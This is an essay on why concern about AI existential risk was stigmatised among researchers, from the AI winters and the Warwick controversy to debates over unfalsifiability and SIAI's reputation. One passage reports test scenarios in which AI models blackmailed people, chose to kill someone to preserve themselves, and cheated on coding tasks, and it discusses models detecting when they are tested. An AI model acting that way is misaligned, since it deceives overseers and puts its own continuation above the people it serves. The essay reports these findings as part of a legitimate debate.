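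The disappointments led to funding cuts. After an advisory committee found in 1966 that machines could not translate general scientific text, the American government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report on AI in 1973, and the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Histories differ on how severe the damage was elsewhere and when this first "AI winter" began. But those Muehlhauser read agreed that by the early to mid 1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be, and to guard against optimistic predictions.

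They also published few dates for human-level AI. A collection of forecasts compiled for MIRI contains only three individual predictions of it, or of something similar, from 1971 to 1992, and two of them are Moravec's. That is very few for two decades, even though Muehlhauser warns that the collection may be badly biased because the people who assembled it knew the futurists' writings better than the machine-learning community's.

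In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984, when the field was again attracting a lot of money, he moderated a panel at which senior researchers warned of a disaster, which they called an AI winter, if expectations rose too high. McDermott proposed to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

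Researchers had also learned to be careful with journalists. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had worked on the robot in the article, said the reporter described things he had never seen it do. The same article claimed that many computer scientists dismissed talk of machines acting on their own as "cybernetic hoopla", but the article is not reliable enough for this to be useful evidence of early ridicule.

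McDermott wanted researchers to stop making promises, but those who did had the same reason to avoid warnings, because warning that machines will soon surpass us means predicting that somebody will soon build such machines. This reason for silence was related to the belief that human-level AI was far off, but distinct from it. A researcher could privately expect human-level AI within twenty years and still say nothing in public, for fear of sounding like someone overselling AI in 1965.

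So the subject was not respectable even before de Garis and Warwick issued their warnings. At least one leading researcher held it in contempt, and AI researchers had learned not to talk about the far future. The early record contains nothing like Krueger's experience in Montreal, where colleagues laughed at a student for raising the subject, but this may be because almost no students raised it. The warnings of the 1990s could therefore still have made the stigma worse.

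### The Christmas Lectures of 2000

Complaints about Warwick's selection began months before the lectures. In September 2000, The Register's *Waking up to Warwick* published the standard reply that Susan Greenfield, head of the Royal Institution, was sending to people who objected. She wrote that their messages had caused her "great concern", but that she could not reverse the decision and would share the correspondence with Channel 4, the broadcaster. She tried to reassure them that lecturers often spoke outside their own research, as she had when she discussed language in her own series.

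Some scientists called Warwick a "buffoon", Times Higher Education reported when the lectures began. Others were shocked that he was following Michael Faraday, who had started the series in 1825. On 21 December, the committee of the SSAISB, Britain's largest society for the study of AI and the simulation of behaviour, attacked him in print, writing that it could "no longer remain silent and keep a clear conscience".

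Colton, who wrote the article, coined the word "computologers" for people who use computer science to tell the future, as astrologers use astronomy. He complained that Warwick had often told the public that robots would enslave us, and that Warwick had become "a masterful self-publicist on fashionable but debatable science". Warwick's skin implant had also annoyed the committee. Colton said that a badge on his shirt would have worked as well, and that the stunt trivialised serious technology such as pacemakers. He ended with the broadcaster Jeremy Paxman's description of Warwick as "either a visionary or a publicity-mad lunatic", and the committee strongly believed that he was not a visionary.

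Colton also wrote that silencing Warwick was the last thing the committee wanted, and that a reasoned debate about our technological future was important. But Times Higher Education reported that the committee's members had discussed complaining to the advertising regulator because the Royal Institution described Warwick as an AI expert. They rejected that idea and were considering a "robots won't rule" conference instead.

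The Royal Institution stood by its choice. Alan Winter, its director of operations, said that it had received 28 complaints and that several looked "remarkably similar", which suggests an organised campaign. He called Warwick a respected academic and a good communicator, and said that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin". He added that the lectures were meant to enthuse young people, not to showcase Warwick's research. Warwick replied that they were "all about exciting kids and people about science".

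At least one member of the audience agreed. Rayner, who worked for a company in Swindon, wrote to the newspaper that he had attended every lecture with his youngest son and found them balanced and thought-provoking. Royal Institution lectures had inspired his interest in science more than 30 years earlier. He thought it sad that academics always seemed to criticise scientists who reached a wide audience, and he hoped the SSAISB would have no influence over future choices. His letter is useful because he was judging the lectures themselves. Greenfield was already answering complaints in September, so some of the 28 complainants had probably objected to Warwick's reputation before he gave any lectures.

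The committee's article contains several components of stigma that Link describes. In it, the committee labels Warwick, applies an unflattering stereotype to him and places him outside the profession. But the committee could do little to him. The lectures went ahead and Channel 4 broadcast them.

Warwick's publicity was a greater risk for people with less power. A 1997 graduate of his department told The Register that a job interviewer had read Warwick's books and press quotes and concluded that a degree in cybernetics must belong to "the realms of fiction". The graduate could not change the interviewer's mind. He later found work elsewhere, but decided to remove the word "cybernetics" from his CV. An anonymous former colleague of Warwick's said that he was embarrassing everyone whose degree title included the word.

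The graduate's story is the clearest report of one person being harmed by another's publicity, but it deserves some caution because it comes from an unsigned letter in a publication that regularly mocked Warwick. The graduate's trouble came from his degree, and he had never warned anybody about AI. His case shows that Warwick's reputation could harm people whose only connection to him was a single word, and a researcher who argued that machines might take over would have had much more in common with Warwick.

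### A reason to keep quiet

Colton wrote of the committee that, to discourage people like Warwick, "we refrain from making predictions about the long-term future of AI". Instead, its members worked on practical tasks such as proving theorems, harmonising melodies and beating chess grandmasters. This is the most direct evidence that sensational warnings made a profession avoid the subject. If Colton meant this literally, a British researcher who discussed where AI would be in fifty years, however carefully, would have been breaking with the habits of the country's main AI society.

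Refusing to talk about the far future was a strange way for sober researchers to discourage predictions about it, because a journalist who wanted one would call Warwick instead. Colton half admitted this when he wrote that AI researchers had been wrong to leave such opinions "largely unchallenged". Because the policy served its stated purpose so badly, we should ask whether it had another purpose.

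The failed forecasts are an obvious possible explanation for the committee's silence. AI researchers had been wary of long-term predictions since the 1970s, and the Lighthill report had given those in Britain a painful reason to be. Warwick did not publish *March of the Machines* until 1997. The committee may well have inherited the habit of silence from an older generation and then explained it by pointing to Warwick. It is more comfortable to tell a newspaper that you don't want to encourage cranks than that your predecessors were badly wrong. Both reasons may have contributed, in which case Warwick prolonged a silence already more than twenty years old.

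The committee also objected to more than sensationalism. Colton said Warwick was no spokesman for AI because his opinions were so far from the majority's. He also complained about stories of "Hollywood-style destruction", so films share some of the blame. He then put the mathematician Roger Penrose in the same category as Warwick, even though Penrose had argued nearly the opposite, that computers would never be intelligent. The committee evidently disliked confident public forecasts about AI from people who didn't represent the field, and some of that dislike would have remained even if Warwick had been calm and cheerful.

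This was also only one committee in one country, and Colton did not say that he had consulted the society's members, let alone researchers abroad. His article is good evidence that some influential British researchers in 2000 connected long-term prediction with a man they despised. We can't infer from it what American or Canadian researchers thought, or how the committee would have treated a sober colleague who took up the "reasoned debate" it asked for.

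### Rees and the AAAI panel

Later critics had other people in mind. The astronomer Martin Rees aimed his "visionary fringe" remark, in *Our Final Century* (2003), at Vinge and Kurzweil. Burden recounts that Rees also compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Geraci later read de Garis as a religious prophet too, but Kurzweil was promising something close to salvation. Rees was not an AI researcher, and the title of his own book shows he was willing to frighten people about the future.

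The best evidence on American AI researchers comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich, who both later became prominent sceptics about existential risk. David Waltz was also a member. He had made one of the three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 (Moravec made the other two), and it had evidently not ruined his standing. The panel's published terms of reference mention Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity, Asimov's robot stories and popular films.

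After months of discussion by email, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They stressed how different their situation was from that of the biologists, whose science was moving very fast in 1975, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. One group on the panel suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

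The panel disagreed, but it gave the subject a serious hearing. Its members thought that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. The leaders of a field don't usually spend months on a topic they are ashamed to be associated with. The report is somewhat condescending when it groups futurists with science-fiction authors and says that they dwell on radical outcomes and overlook everything else AI might do.

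The panel also reacted to publicity in the opposite way from the British committee. British researchers had taken an excitable professor as a reason to say nothing about the long term, but Kurzweil's equally excitable optimism helped persuade the Americans to hold a meeting about it. Some panel members believed that non-experts had come to see the matter as urgent, and the report gives as its example Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. Kurzweil is the only futurist whom Horvitz and Selman name, and they use him to represent the utopians. They cite popular novels and films to illustrate the fear of catastrophe.

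Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who chaired the panel with Horvitz, put its attitude more bluntly in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later. He recalled that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and that the panel had felt they were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. This is the closest American equivalent to Colton's complaint, and it supports the outsider explanation as much as the sensationalism one. "Alarmist" could also refer either to the tone of the warnings or to an overestimate of the danger. Selman wrote that many researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Better machine vision would not make an alarming tone more acceptable, so the panel's doubts were probably more about how close the danger was.

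### De Garis's absence

None of these critics mentions de Garis. Colton attacked Warwick and Penrose, Rees picked out Vinge and Kurzweil, and Horvitz and Selman named only Kurzweil. The omission is most surprising at AAAI, whose own magazine had opened an issue with de Garis's warning in 1989. Some twenty-five years later, Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, remembered such warnings as coming from outside the field. He may have forgotten de Garis, never known of the article, or not counted him as a colleague.

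A handful of published documents cannot show that de Garis had no effect. The chairs of an official panel have good reasons not to call a fellow researcher a crank, and people usually ask questions like the one put to Goertzel, whether de Garis was "truly insane", in private. Colton's committee did criticize Warwick openly, but he was lecturing on British television, and it had less reason to write about de Garis, who was working in Brussels at the time. Still, Warwick's critics said in print that he was harming their field, and nobody has yet produced a similar complaint about de Garis.

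## Published objections that the risk could not be tested

Many sceptics dismissed AI existential risk because they thought nobody could test the claim, a reason that did not depend on Warwick or de Garis. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. On this view, people who present a theory as science even though it fits whatever happens are doing pseudoscience. Because "pseudoscience" is also an insult, the objection could have produced a stigma even if no professor had made sensational warnings.

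Some sceptics who called the risk untestable meant that no observation could ever refute it, some that nobody could run the relevant experiments yet, and some that nobody could justify a probability for it. One of these objections can apply to a claim when the others don't. In 1900 nobody could check whether the far side of the Moon had mountains, but people knew what kind of observation would settle the question. If an insurer gives a house a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year, watching that house cannot refute the figure, but the insurer can justify it from the records of other houses.

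### What the sceptics wrote

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman told an interviewer that it was futile to study the safety of human-level AI seriously while nobody understood how such AI would work. He compared it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars, and called the whole context "still absurdly speculative". He did not mind people raising awareness or sketching possibilities. Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who quote him in a 2023 survey of scepticism about AI risk, reply that researchers have published a good deal of safety work anyway. Their reply does not address Littman's objection that such work might not apply to the machines people eventually build.

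The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar complaint more rudely in a talk in Zagreb, which he published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the line with approval.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that claims about future AI can become impossible to refute. He imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would not know its limits and might expect it to work forever, as a prism does, without recharging. Brooks thought people treated future AI as the same kind of magic, which turned arguments about it into matters of faith. If a sceptic names something a superintelligence could not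 do, a believer can always reply that it would find a way. Newton could also have made the opposite mistake, however, by dismissing what the phone could do. Brooks's objection is a good one to claims of unlimited powers, but a poor one to the claim that a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist interference, which requires no magic.

Other sceptics objected to the probabilities. Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, whom Yampolskiy quotes in his 2021 survey, wrote in 2017 that the probability of the singularity was difficult to estimate meaningfully, and in the same sentence called it "exceedingly small". Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argued that every doomsday scenario requires a long series of steps, and that the failure of any one of them would prevent the apocalypse. If there are ten steps and each has a 50% chance of happening, the chance of catastrophe is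 about one in a thousand. But if each has a 90% chance, it is about 35%, so the result depends heavily on the probability of each step, not only on the number of steps. Shermer's objection also conflicts with the complaint that nothing could refute the claim, because a scenario with ten necessary steps could be refuted at any one of them.

### The Noema argument

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues developed the argument from probability at length in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema magazine article responding to that year's statement on extinction. Three of the four worked at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, so they were publicly disagreeing with a colleague who had signed the statement.

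They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. They write that species have wiped out others by competing with them for resources, hunting or over-consuming them, or changing their environment. AI currently does none of these on its own. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve us, as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. For this to change, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

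Richards and colleagues think the risk can be tested. They list observations that would make them take it more seriously, and they expect to make those observations in time. But they object to calling extinction a global priority when the unknowns multiply the further ahead we look. They compare the case for doing so to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else.

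This is a fair reply to anyone who uses infinities, but the case for concern does not depend on them. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would be a priority by any ordinary standard. The objection therefore depends on the probability being very low, and if the unknowns multiply as we look ahead, a confident low estimate is as hard to defend as a high one. The checkpoints are also less reassuring than they look, because companies could automate each step for profit without anyone treating it as a warning, and a machine that still needed people could wait until it no longer did.

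Richards and colleagues add that most AI researchers would refuse to ban AI research or bomb data centres, and infer from this that these researchers regard extinction as a distant likelihood. De Garis is a counterexample to this inference, because he went on building artificial brains despite his own forecast.

### How the surveys sort the objections

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey gives some idea of how typical these complaints are. It has 35 named objections in six groups:

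| Group | Objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far off |
| Technical | 13 | We can always turn it off |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do safety research today |
| Ethics | 4 | The smarter beings should win |
| Bias | 6 | Most AI researchers are not worried |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent problems |

None of the 35 headings concerns unfalsifiability or sensational academics. The closest objection to unfalsifiability is that nobody can do safety research without a superintelligence to experiment on, for which Yampolskiy cites Cegłowski. On sensationalism, he describes "Terminator-aversion". He thinks many researchers have seen so much sensational press coverage that they equate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood pseudoscience. He cites de Garis for the prediction of a global war and for the view that humanity should make room for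 superior beings, but does not blame de Garis for anyone's scepticism.

Yampolskiy also lists objections that he leaves for later work. Some of these are closer to stigma, including the claims that AI risk is science fiction, that the people who study it are uneducated or crazy, and that raising it makes the public misunderstand science. The last claim is much like Colton's complaint about Warwick. Another objection is that the speaker does not want to anger important AI researchers who might retaliate, which is a fear of stigma rather than an argument about AI.

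Yampolskiy's survey is not neutral, since he likens denial of AI risk to denial of climate change and sorts the objections in order to answer them. But he concedes that nobody can test the safety of superintelligent systems that do not exist, so he calls doubts about them scepticism and reserves "denial" for doubts about existing systems.

The 2023 survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy groups objections by the mistake they think each contains. Its first four headings cover time, uncertainty, competing priorities and impossibility. Littman and Shermer both appear under uncertainty, but Littman's complaint was about experiments and Shermer's was about a chain of improbable steps, so a reply to one can easily fail to answer the other.

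### What the replies answer

One reply is that we can sometimes test parts of a claim about future machines now. The best example comes from a critic, Thorstad (2024), whose *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats Good's intelligence explosion as a claim about growth. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares such figures with the record of real research, where good ideas tend to become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in spending kept Moore's law going.

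Thorstad also cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population is about eight billion, so growth forecasts can be tested by measurement and found wrong. This does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because machines might add researchers faster than ideas become harder to find, but it is evidence against the objection that no observation could count against one.

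In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport objects that supposing a machine can build better machines avoids the question of how to build such a machine. He writes that he will worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. His objection is reasonable if the supposition is used in place of evidence. But Newport bases his doubts on the observation that coding models struggled to produce more than simple demonstrations, and a better model could prove him wrong about that. He is objecting to a lack of evidence, and he has said what kind would change his mind.

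A second reply is that no field can observe a single fatal event in advance. Cegłowski himself gave the example of physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus and release energy, and the physicists needed to know whether this reaction would sustain itself. They could not test this safely, but they calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it released it. Cegłowski called the concern legitimate, so he did not think a warning had to wait for a direct experiment.

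The example shows only that a risk can be assessed without a direct test. The physicists had a theory whose parts they had checked in other experiments, but in 2016 nobody had a comparable theory of a superintelligence's goals.

In a discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a critic raised this objection by comparing predictions about AI with climate forecasts. A forecast for 2100 need not include tomorrow's weather, but it nearly always implies something about 2040 and 2070. Someone replied that people as early as Leonardo da Vinci guessed that humans would fly, long before anyone had built a working aircraft. Leonardo was right, but he had seen birds fly, and his guess included no date by which his contemporaries could have judged it wrong. A prediction that AI will one day kill everyone has the same defect. Although it could come true, no amount of waiting can refute it.

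A prediction of catastrophe can be tested if it includes a date. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post, also criticises him for holding dramatic and seemingly overconfident beliefs about technology at each stage of his career. Critics who hold this record against him are treating at least some of his claims as testable. Shariatmadari correctly adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right, but that possibility is not a reason to believe one.

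Getting testable claims from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares has sometimes been difficult. Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, quotes a forum user who was frustrated that attempts to agree on bets with the two had produced only one, about when AI would solve a mathematics olympiad challenge. The user thought that bet had little to do with extinction.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book

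In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like present methods will end up with goals alien to ours, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill us as a side effect of pursuing those goals. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the most direct accusation so far that the risk is untestable. They have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and, as they note at the start, their critics say their work will destroy the world.

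They accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. Instead they ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, and call the book's thesis "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none. This complaint is narrower and better than Cegłowski's, because people can now test such predictions on existing AI systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems in an online appendix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic constructed, another Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so they are better evidence that AIs have human drives than alien ones. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict AIs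 plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it doing so.

These replies undermine the charge in the essay's title. If the examples favour one theory over another, observations do bear on the question, and failing to find the plots a theory predicts is evidence that the theory is wrong. The charge makes more sense as a criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares argue, because people can defend a refutable theory in a way that never lets anything refute it. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two did not foresee language models or how easily companies would make them friendly, and then maintained that their views had always been compatible with both.

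In a LessWrong reply titled *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. disputes the essay's reading of the evidence. S.K. points to a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals, which is hard to call a human vice. S.K. also argues that the absence of murderous plots proves little, because no existing model could survive without people or take over the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay thought it didn't matter whether an AI's drives were alien, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

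S.K. also argues that advanced models probably detect when people are testing them. This may be true, but it revives the original complaint. If bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour only shows that the model has detected the test, no result can count against the theory. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies means to poison the office. The comparison is too simple, since we have long experience of coworkers and none of superintelligent machines. But they are right that good behaviour must be at least some evidence against the theory.

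How much a passed test counts as evidence of safety depends on how well a dangerous system could pretend to be safe. Suppose a safe system passes a test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test. One pass then lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 48%, and ten independent passes lower it to 28%. But if a system that recognises one test recognises them all, the passes are not independent, and ten provide little more evidence than one. Researchers have run experiments on real systems, which answers the objection that nobody could. The experiments answer the objection about refutation only when people say beforehand which results would count against their view, and they do not yet provide an agreed probability of extinction.

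Other critics of the book made their case without claiming that the risk could not be tested. Kraus (2025) presented the matter as open in the title of a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Cegłowski's line about experiments was no longer accurate by the time Boing Boing repeated it in June 2026.

### Disbelief or stigma

Cegłowski's comparison with string theory is a problem for the view that untestability caused the stigma, because ridicule evidently does not follow testability very closely. String theorists propose that the basic particles are tiny vibrating strings, and nobody has found a decisive experiment to check this. Some physicists criticise them severely for it, but string theorists hold chairs at leading universities. Philosophers also build respectable careers on questions that no experiment will settle. The belief that the Earth is flat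 is easy to test, yet people ridicule those who hold it far more than they ridicule string theorists. Barnett and colleagues say that flat-Earth belief is less like theology than the book is, because it at least starts from observation.

Academic philosophers also took the intelligence explosion seriously. David Chalmers defended the idea at length in 2010, though he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted a special issue to it in 2012. Thorstad disbelieves the idea almost completely and thinks its falsity should be uncontroversial, but he showed no sign of treating it as stigmatized and spent 25 pages of *Philosophical Studies* arguing against it.

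The dates also weaken this explanation. Littman, Cegłowski, Brooks and the others made their complaints in 2015 or later, after the ridicule that Krueger met in 2013. Samuel told Wiener in 1960 that his claims were wrong, not that they were untestable. Some members of the 2009 AAAI panel even wanted researchers to study the intelligence explosion. The nearest early example is Colton's comparison of Warwick with astrologers, but Colton was attacking one man's public predictions. The dates don't refute the explanation, because sceptics may have held the objection for years before *Superintelligence* gave them something prominent to answer.

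Untestability probably did more harm because the claim was also alarming. String theorists do not accuse colleagues of doing work that may kill everyone, and people find an accusation more irritating than a speculation when neither can be checked. The religious insults also depended on both the untestability and the alarm. Cegłowski called the worry "Religion 2.0" and a "nerd Apocalypse", and mocked the promise of immortality along with the threat of doom, as we would expect if untestable claims put people off whether they were hopeful or frightening. But nobody compares string theory to the end of the world. Critics based their jokes on the apocalypse, which had been part of the argument since Good's warning of 1959.

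## Accounts of the outsider and internet-forum problem

After Good, academics mostly left the intelligence explosion to other people. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, observed that the discussion had largely moved to internet forums, popular books and media, and workshops organised by SIAI. Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind, thought academics' resistance to the idea was a shame.

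Chalmers suspected that academics resisted the idea because of its speculative flavour, and he did not blame the places where people discussed it. If he was right, academics would have stayed away wherever the discussion took place, and amateurs would have taken up the idea because nobody else wanted it, so the forums would be a result of the resistance. If academics instead disliked the forums and the people on them, the same speculation should have done better in a journal under a professor's name. Good's case suggests that the forums were not the original problem. He was an eminent academic who wrote decades before internet forums existed, and Chalmers notes that his 1965 article was still "largely unappreciated at the time".

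Chalmers's article allows a rough test of whether a respectable setting helped. He wrote it partly to bring the subject to academic philosophers and scientists, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four that treated a singularity as likely, eleven that were at least sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were wholeheartedly sceptical. By his classification, six of the eight AI researchers were on the favourable side.

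One of the two sceptical AI researchers was Drew McDermott, who in 1976 had placed AI on the border of "crackpottery". He disputed Chalmers's premises in detail and thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved more attention. Susan Greenfield, who had defended the choice of Warwick for the Christmas Lectures, was another wholehearted sceptic. Chalmers complained that four of the seven had not really engaged with his arguments, but he did not report being mocked for them.

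The test is weak because people embarrassed by a subject don't usually agree to write about it. Several of the commentators, including Bostrom, Goertzel and Kurzweil, had been discussing the idea for years. The outsiders had also helped to interest at least one distinguished academic, Chalmers, in the subject. He first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, prompted him to think about it further.

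### How one speaker could discredit a subject

In 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics argued that SIAI was driving such people away, and described in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* how this could happen. A listener hears Yudkowsky make an incredible claim and thinks less of his claims in general. If the listener also knows that Yudkowsky wants to reduce existential risk, they think less of that cause too, perhaps half-consciously. The reaction is stronger if the claim sounds like a bid for status. Other people, who may never have heard the claim, then avoid the subject because they don't want to be associated with it. This can happen even if the claim is true.

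The student's example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, his colleague Michael Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Yudkowsky also said he knew of nobody at the time who could replace him on the project.

The student's account is a version of the theory that sensational claims did the harm, with Yudkowsky in the place of de Garis. It mentions neither de Garis nor Warwick, and it concerns a different kind of sensational claim. The mathematicians were supposedly put off by how important Yudkowsky thought he was, whereas de Garis's critics could object to his predictions of a war and billions of deaths. If the student was right, the harm came mainly from boastfulness rather than amateur status, so a boastful professor could also have done a lot of harm.

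The student's evidence came from acquaintances in graduate school. Most of the clever ones who knew of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible, and the student believed that hearing of him had made them less inclined to think about existential risk. The student did not say how many people this was or give an example of anyone who avoided the subject for fear of the association. The student also could not know whether these people would have been more interested if they had never heard of him, since mathematicians who hadn't may have been just as uninterested.

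Carl Shulman, a researcher at SIAI, accepted that it had done some harm to the cause but thought its overall effect was positive. If a talk persuades five people to work on the problem and convinces fifty that it is ridiculous, Shulman could reasonably call the talk a success, because fifty people who were never going to help are a small loss. But those fifty would still add to the stigma. Vassar, as the student understood him, thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. Even if he was right, people who would make poor recruits can still ridicule the good ones.

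In February 2014, after SIAI had become MIRI, the student added a note to the post. It said that the concerns had been legitimate but rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI, mattered less than they had seemed to at the time, and no longer applied to MIRI. The note weakens the post as evidence that SIAI did great damage, but the student did not retract the mechanism the post described.

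Some readers thought the post understated the problem. One newcomer, whom Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already persuaded to take technological risks more seriously, kept noticing "red flags" that others would see as signs of crackpottery. The worst was a recent quarrel in which a contributor, Roko, left the site after what the newcomer described as abuse. The newcomer thought a stranger who read about it would reasonably suspect a cult. Two other commenters applied published cult checklists to LessWrong and disagreed about whether it met them. These complaints were not about whether AI was dangerous, so they are the discussion's clearest support for the outsider explanation.

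The commenters also unintentionally demonstrated the student's mechanism. One pointed out that Goertzel had read Yudkowsky's work and remained unconvinced. Another replied that Goertzel believed in psychic phenomena, so his doubts were not strong evidence against Yudkowsky. A third called this argument "genuinely terrible". The second commenter was judging Goertzel's opinion of AI by his belief in psychic phenomena, much as the mathematicians had supposedly judged existential risk by Yudkowsky's opinion of himself.

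Someone who can't check an argument about AI can sensibly consider whether the person making it shows good judgement elsewhere. But it is a mistake to think less of the subject because the speaker has poor judgement. If Goertzel is wrong about telepathy, that is a reason to trust him less, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

### Karnofsky and the missing experts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in a blog post, GiveWell (2010), that AI carried enormous risks and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". However, he did not think SIAI was a good place to give money.

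Some of the objections in Karnofsky's (2012) *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* concerned SIAI's arguments. SIAI hoped to prove that a superintelligence would be "Friendly", meaning that its goals were compatible with ours. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof and found no mistake, the chance of disaster would be above 90% if anyone switched the machine on, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

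Karnofsky also thought SIAI had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent instead carries out whatever action it scores highest. Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI could also be a tool. Neither objection depends on Yudkowsky's education, and Bostrom or Russell would have had to answer them too.

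Other objections were about the organisation. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), SIAI had named the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as its most impressive supporters. It said Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal of its ideas without finding one. Karnofsky thought that claims with such enormous implications should have won better endorsements if SIAI had argued them well, and Thiel's public talks suggested to him that Thiel disagreed with SIAI's ideas.

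Karnofsky added that SIAI's staff seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, without the achievements to support that belief, and that they spent too much time on LessWrong posts. He was also troubled by the theft of $118,803 from SIAI in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget that year. Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's director, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones that SIAI had not clearly answered. When someone reposted this part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, one commenter wrote that the people at SIAI "smell totally unlike scientists and quite like philosophers".

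Despite all this, Karnofsky called existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. If the student's theory were right, his low opinion of SIAI should have spread to its subject, but it had not. However, he had spent years talking to SIAI's supporters and had read most of Yudkowsky's writings on rationality. Somebody who knew only the remark about the meteorite had less reason to separate the subject from SIAI.

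Karnofsky later decided that he had misread experts' silence. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that many people he spoke to had found SIAI's views "wacky" and "silly". He had assumed that the ideas were unpopular for a reason, and that the relevant experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it "for fear of appearing unserious", and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

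If Karnofsky was right, the stigma helped sustain itself. Researchers kept quiet to protect their reputations, and outsiders took their silence as a sign that the claims were bad. So the subject was left to people researchers did not respect, which gave researchers another reason to keep quiet. This cycle could continue for years even if nobody remembered de Garis, but it does not explain how the silence began. Much of the evidence is also second-hand, from friends describing their colleagues, and Karnofsky wrote it down after he had started funding work on AI risk.

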